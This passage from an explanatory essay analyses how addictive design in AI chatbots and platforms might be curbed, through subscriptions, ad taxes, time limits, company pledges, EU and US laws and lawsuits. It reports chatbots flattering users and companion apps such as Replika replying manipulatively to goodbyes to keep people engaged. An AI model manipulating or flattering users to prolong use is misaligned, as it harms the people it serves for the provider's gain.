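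Asking people later doesn't help if they still like what harms them, as with the flattering chatbot in the three-week experiment. Better measurement also doesn't stop providers from harming users when doing so is profitable. In the two-chatbot game, a provider with a perfect measure of welfare would know how much its engaging design harms users, but the measure wouldn't give it any reason to care.

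### Charging for access instead of attention

A provider that charges a fixed price has less reason to keep people using its product for longer. Ichihashi and Kim solve a version of their model in which each service charges users a price to join and earns nothing from their attention. Every provider then sets addictiveness to zero, because it can charge more for a better service.

The user can still be worse off. Ichihashi and Kim prove that she always is when there are two or more providers, her total attention is fixed, and she loses nothing by giving it. She is also worse off in the earlier worked example when her attention capacity is 0.6.

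| Market | Addictiveness | Price of each service | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free service | 0 | 0 | 0.151 |
| Two free rivals | 0.070 | 0 | 0.112 |
| One paid service | 0 | 0.151 | 0 |
| Two paid rivals | 0 | 0.067 | 0.084 |

Two paid services are worth 0.218 to the user before payment, but she pays 0.134 for them, which leaves her with 0.084. Each provider can charge the full value its service adds to the other one. The two free services are worse but leave her with a larger net benefit.

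This is because a user can more easily threaten to quit one service when both are addictive. If she quits, she spends the freed time on the other service, where an extra minute is worth more to her if that service is addictive. Moving her time is worth 0.206 when the services are free and 0.192 when they are paid. Free rivals therefore have to leave her better off than paid rivals do to keep her.

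This is a reason to doubt that a subscription is always better for users, but I don't think it is a reason to prefer addictive products. Unlike the user in the model, a naive user ignores the harm when she joins, so her threat to quit does little to restrain companies that offer free services. Charging a fixed price still removes a company's incentive to make its service addictive.

The model also has users pay once. Real subscribers decide every month whether to renew, and a provider may try to get them to renew by making them attached to its product. Replika sells subscriptions, and in the audit of companion apps, nearly a third of its replies to goodbyes were manipulative.

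Anthropic's finances show that a leading provider can grow without advertisers. Its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing reported $16.3 billion in first-half revenue from subscriptions and metered use of its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. But Anthropic concentrates on businesses and developers, so its success doesn't show that a billion ordinary users would pay for a chatbot.

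### Taxing digital advertising

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson want governments to make advertising less attractive as a business model. In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), they proposed a 50 per cent tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. If OpenAI's advertising revenue stayed at its post-holiday rate of $3 billion a year and all of it counted as digital advertising revenue, the company would owe $1.25 billion a year.

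Such a tax makes products less addictive only if addictiveness costs the provider something. In the basic version of Ichihashi and Kim's model it costs nothing, so a provider that keeps half its revenue still wants as much attention as it can get. In another version, an addictiveness of d costs each provider 5d². The tax halves the reward for capturing attention but not this cost, so each provider chooses d = 0.025 instead of 0.05, and the user's payoff rises from 0.142 to 0.181. A tax on profit would not have this effect, because it would reduce the cost and the reward in the same proportion.

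The tax could also push companies toward subscriptions, which is much of its purpose, but some people would lose free access. In the example from Ji and colleagues where a quarter of users get no useful service, their formulas imply that a 50 per cent tax on all advertising revenue would raise that share to 37.5 per cent. The people who value the service least would lose it, while some who value it more would move to an ad-free plan, raising the share of users on that plan from about 15 to 28 per cent.

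Governments have so far tried only much lower rates. In 2022, Maryland introduced a digital advertising tax with a top rate of 10 per cent, and companies challenged it in court. In the example above, a 10 per cent tax would lower d only from 0.05 to 0.045. The $500 million threshold in Acemoglu and Johnson's proposal would exempt small companion apps, including some that put the most pressure on users.

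### Limiting how long people can use a product

Ichihashi and Kim also study a "digital curfew", which limits the total time users can spend on all services. This can help users because providers have less reason to make a service addictive when users have no more time to spend.

A monopolist sets addictiveness to zero if the user's time is limited to what she would have spent on a harmless version of the service. When two or more services compete, no limit on total time achieves this, because each service can still take time from the others. The table shows the results of several limits for the two free, competing services in the worked example.

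| Limit on total time | Addictiveness | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.163 | 0.072 |
| 0.54 | 0.057 | 0.113 |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.074 |

The best limit is about 0.54. A stricter limit makes the services even less addictive, but it also takes away time the user would have enjoyed. Even the best limit gives her only about a third of the 0.307 she would get from two harmless services.

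Ichihashi and Kim's general result is more limited than the table. If users have time to spare before the limit takes effect, the result guarantees that some curfew helps them. If they already spend all the time they have, the guarantee doesn't hold, and a curfew might only make them worse off.

A separate limit for each service does better. Suppose the user may spend at most 0.693 on each, the amount she would choose if both were harmless. Then neither provider can gain time by becoming more addictive, and she gets the full 0.307. But a regulator would have to know how long people would use a harmless version of each product, and that time would be different for someone who writes software with a chatbot all day.

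Users can't bring about this improvement individually. One person's limit doesn't change how a provider designs its product, so in the model everyone chooses the highest limit available, although all would gain if they lowered their limits together. Real people do set limits for themselves, as the phone experiment showed, because limits help with self-control even when the product stays the same. A common limit might also lead to better design.

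Several Asian governments have tried limits on gaming. According to Ichihashi and Kim, Thailand barred young people from playing online games between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. in 2003, and South Korea passed a similar law in 2011, which it later abolished. China's 2007 system required games to reduce or stop rewards after a player had played for a certain number of hours. This makes the game less tempting when more play is most likely to be unwanted, while still allowing people to continue.

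The European Union may soon try a broader version. The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, would limit 13- and 14-year-olds to an hour a day on social media (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). Ichihashi and Kim's results suggest that a limit of an hour on each service, rather than an hour in total, would do more to stop providers from taking children's time from one another, but it would also allow children more time online.

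### What companies have promised

Providers could also restrain themselves. Besides its promises about ChatGPT's answers and the time users spend on it, OpenAI has said that it will always offer a way to avoid ads. During its first test of ads, it kept them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and from users it believed were under 18. Free users, including those who couldn't pay for a subscription, could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

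Anthropic made a simpler promise, to keep Claude free of ads. It reasoned that companies tend to expand advertising once their revenue targets depend on it, so limits that were clear at first become blurred. Anyone can check whether Claude carries ads, whereas only OpenAI's staff can see whether the company optimises for time spent. But Anthropic has not ruled out changing its policy, and says only that it would be open about its reasons. Its stock-market listing would also bring in new shareholders, who may want Claude to carry ads.

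Neither promise binds any other company. If the first provider in the two-chatbot game credibly promises to stay restrained, the second still earns more with the engaging design, so its best choice doesn't change. Anthropic accepts that other companies may reasonably choose differently, and some have. Ji and colleagues note that Microsoft has ad formats made for its Copilot assistant, and that Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its apps.

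A company can still profit from a promise if it attracts users, which is presumably part of why Anthropic advertises its lack of ads. The promise may also have legal force, because American consumer law treats a company's false public statements about its product as deceptive. But proving that OpenAI had broken its promise about time spent would require internal documents.

A joint promise would be stronger, and the providers might profit from a shared cap. But a law avoids two problems with a joint promise. Competitors who agree on how to design their products may violate competition law, and each would have to trust the others on choices that are hard to see from outside.

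### Which laws apply

Most of the rules that deal directly with engagement are new or still proposals. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force; findings against TikTok are preliminary | Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks from their design |
| New York's companion chatbot law | In force since November 2025 | Regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human; help for suicidal users |
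| California's companion chatbot law | In force since January 2026 | Similar duties, with extra protection for minors and a right to sue |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force since July 2026 | Providers must not foster unhealthy dependence |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Age limits, time limits and rules for chatbots open to minors |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | No manipulative design; an off switch for addictive features |
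| US Youth AI Privacy Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2026 | No chatbot advertising to minors |

### The European case against TikTok

The case against TikTok is the most direct test so far of whether a government can make a platform less engaging. In February 2026, the Commission found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations encourage people to keep scrolling on "autopilot". It also found that TikTok had neither assessed this risk properly nor done enough to reduce it.

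The Commission found that users could easily dismiss TikTok's existing screen-time tools, and that its parental controls took time and skill to set up. It therefore asked for changes to the product itself, such as turning off endless scrolling after a while and adding effective breaks, including at night.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission still issued further preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and in November, on the app's main "For You" feed (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

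The November findings bear most directly on TikTok's core business. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a person interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials told journalists they were "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement. The officials believed this was the first enforcement action of its kind in the world.

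None of these findings is final. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped to earn $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. Even a fine that large might not be enough by itself, so the power to make a company change its design matters more. If an addictive design added 2 per cent to a company's turnover each year and a case took four years, the company would gain 8 per cent of a year's turnover before paying a fine of at most 6 per cent.

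Enforcement against one company can also push its users to a rival with the same features. This risk is smaller here because the same duties apply to every very large platform, and Isola expects the findings to matter for other platforms with similar feeds.

### An off switch for addictive features

The Digital Fairness Act would reach far beyond the largest platforms. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, write that it and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, explains that adults could switch off features if the company designed them to encourage compulsive use or should have foreseen that they would. The proposal would also require online subscriptions to be easy to cancel, which addresses the fourth premise by making it easier to leave.

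European consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", and the proposed Digital Fairness Act makes clear that continuing to use a service is one of them (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). This may matter a great deal for chatbots, because a companion app that pleads with its user not to log off would then be trying to influence a protected decision, even though no money changes hands.

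In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves too much of the work to users, which is a weakness of the off switch. The Commission's own complaint about TikTok's screen-time tools supports her objection.

Suppose that in the two-chatbot game a fifth of users switch the engaging features off, reducing the provider's gain from offering them from 1 to 0.8. This protects those users, but the provider still does better with the engaging design and will keep giving it to everyone else. If the features were off by default, the provider would have to persuade users that they were worth turning on. Adults who want endless scrolling could still have it.

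The Commission estimates that the whole package could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 per person in the EU. The estimate covers many other practices, such as subscription traps, so the benefit from less addictive design alone would be smaller.

The European Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply only a year after the law entered into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could then enforce some of the rules itself, with fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

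### Rules for chatbots that act like friends

New York and California were the first American states to regulate companion chatbots. New York requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law is similar, but it requires the three-hourly reminders only for users the operator knows are minors, and those reminders must also suggest taking a break. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

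These laws may help people in a crisis, but they barely affect the incentive to prolong conversations. An app could keep a user for another minute and a half at each goodbye without triggering a three-hour reminder. An early version of California's bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part.

China's draft rules address engagement more directly. The version that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing products with the goal of replacing human contact or fostering dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. The last rule targets the behaviour that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

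The EU's KIDS Act would likewise regulate both what a chatbot tells its users and how it relates to them. Companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may appear only after months. A strict regulator might treat any warmth as a risk, while a lenient one might accept a two-week trial that was too short to detect dependence.

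Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which he proposed after questioning seven AI companies about their safeguards, is much narrower. It would ban chatbot advertising to minors. OpenAI already withheld ads from minors during its first test, so the bill might not cost it much. The bill would mainly hold OpenAI's rivals to the same standard and stop OpenAI from abandoning that standard later. But it wouldn't affect a companion app that earns its money from teenagers' subscriptions.

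### Addictive design in court

American courts have begun to treat addictive design as a possible product defect. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, disputed the verdict, and Google said it planned to appeal.

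The case depended on the design of the apps because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. If higher courts accept this distinction between design and content, features such as endless scrolling could become expensive. An award of $6 million is trivial for Meta, but 2,000 similar awards would total $12 billion.

Chatbot companies may find it harder to rely on that protection, because their own models write the replies. In the best-known case, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, claiming its chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging it had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. The claims in both suits are allegations,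 and the settlement did not determine whether Character.AI's design was at fault.

### How disclosure, design rules and liability compare

Disclosure changes a provider's choice only if enough users act on it. In the two-chatbot game, suppose some users leave an engaging provider for a restrained one once they know the difference, while the rest behave as before. If fewer than a third leave, both providers still choose the engaging design. If between a third and a half leave, one provider chooses restraint and serves them, while the other keeps the engaging design and serves the rest. Both choose restraint only if more than half leave. A warning can therefore sort users between good and bad products without improving the bad ones, much as in Banchio and colleagues' model.

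A design rule doesn't depend on users. If it removes the engaging design, both providers earn 5 instead of 4, so they may not object. Such a rule is hard to write, though. A ban on endless scrolling is easy to enforce, but a company can replace the scrolling with something the ban doesn't mention. A broader ban, such as one on fostering dependence, covers almost everything and is hard to apply. Flattery is especially hard to regulate this way because it depends on the tone of millions of different conversations.

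Liability lets providers choose their own designs but makes them pay for the harm those designs cause. In the game, restraint becomes the better choice once the expected payment exceeds 1. If a court would order a payment of 10, but only one harmful design in 20 led to a successful claim, the expected payment would be 0.5 and restraint would still be the worse choice. Liability deters a company even less if it expects to go out of business before the case ends.

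Liability is most likely to work for severe harm that a court can trace to a product, as in the cases about teenagers. It works much less well for losses of a few dollars, like those in the phone experiment, because nobody will sue alone over so little, and plaintiffs in a class action would have to show what the design did to people who also enjoyed the product. For such losses, a rule that leaves addictive features off until the user asks for them looks more promising than a warning or a lawsuit, because it protects people who do nothing, and those who want the features can easily turn them on.
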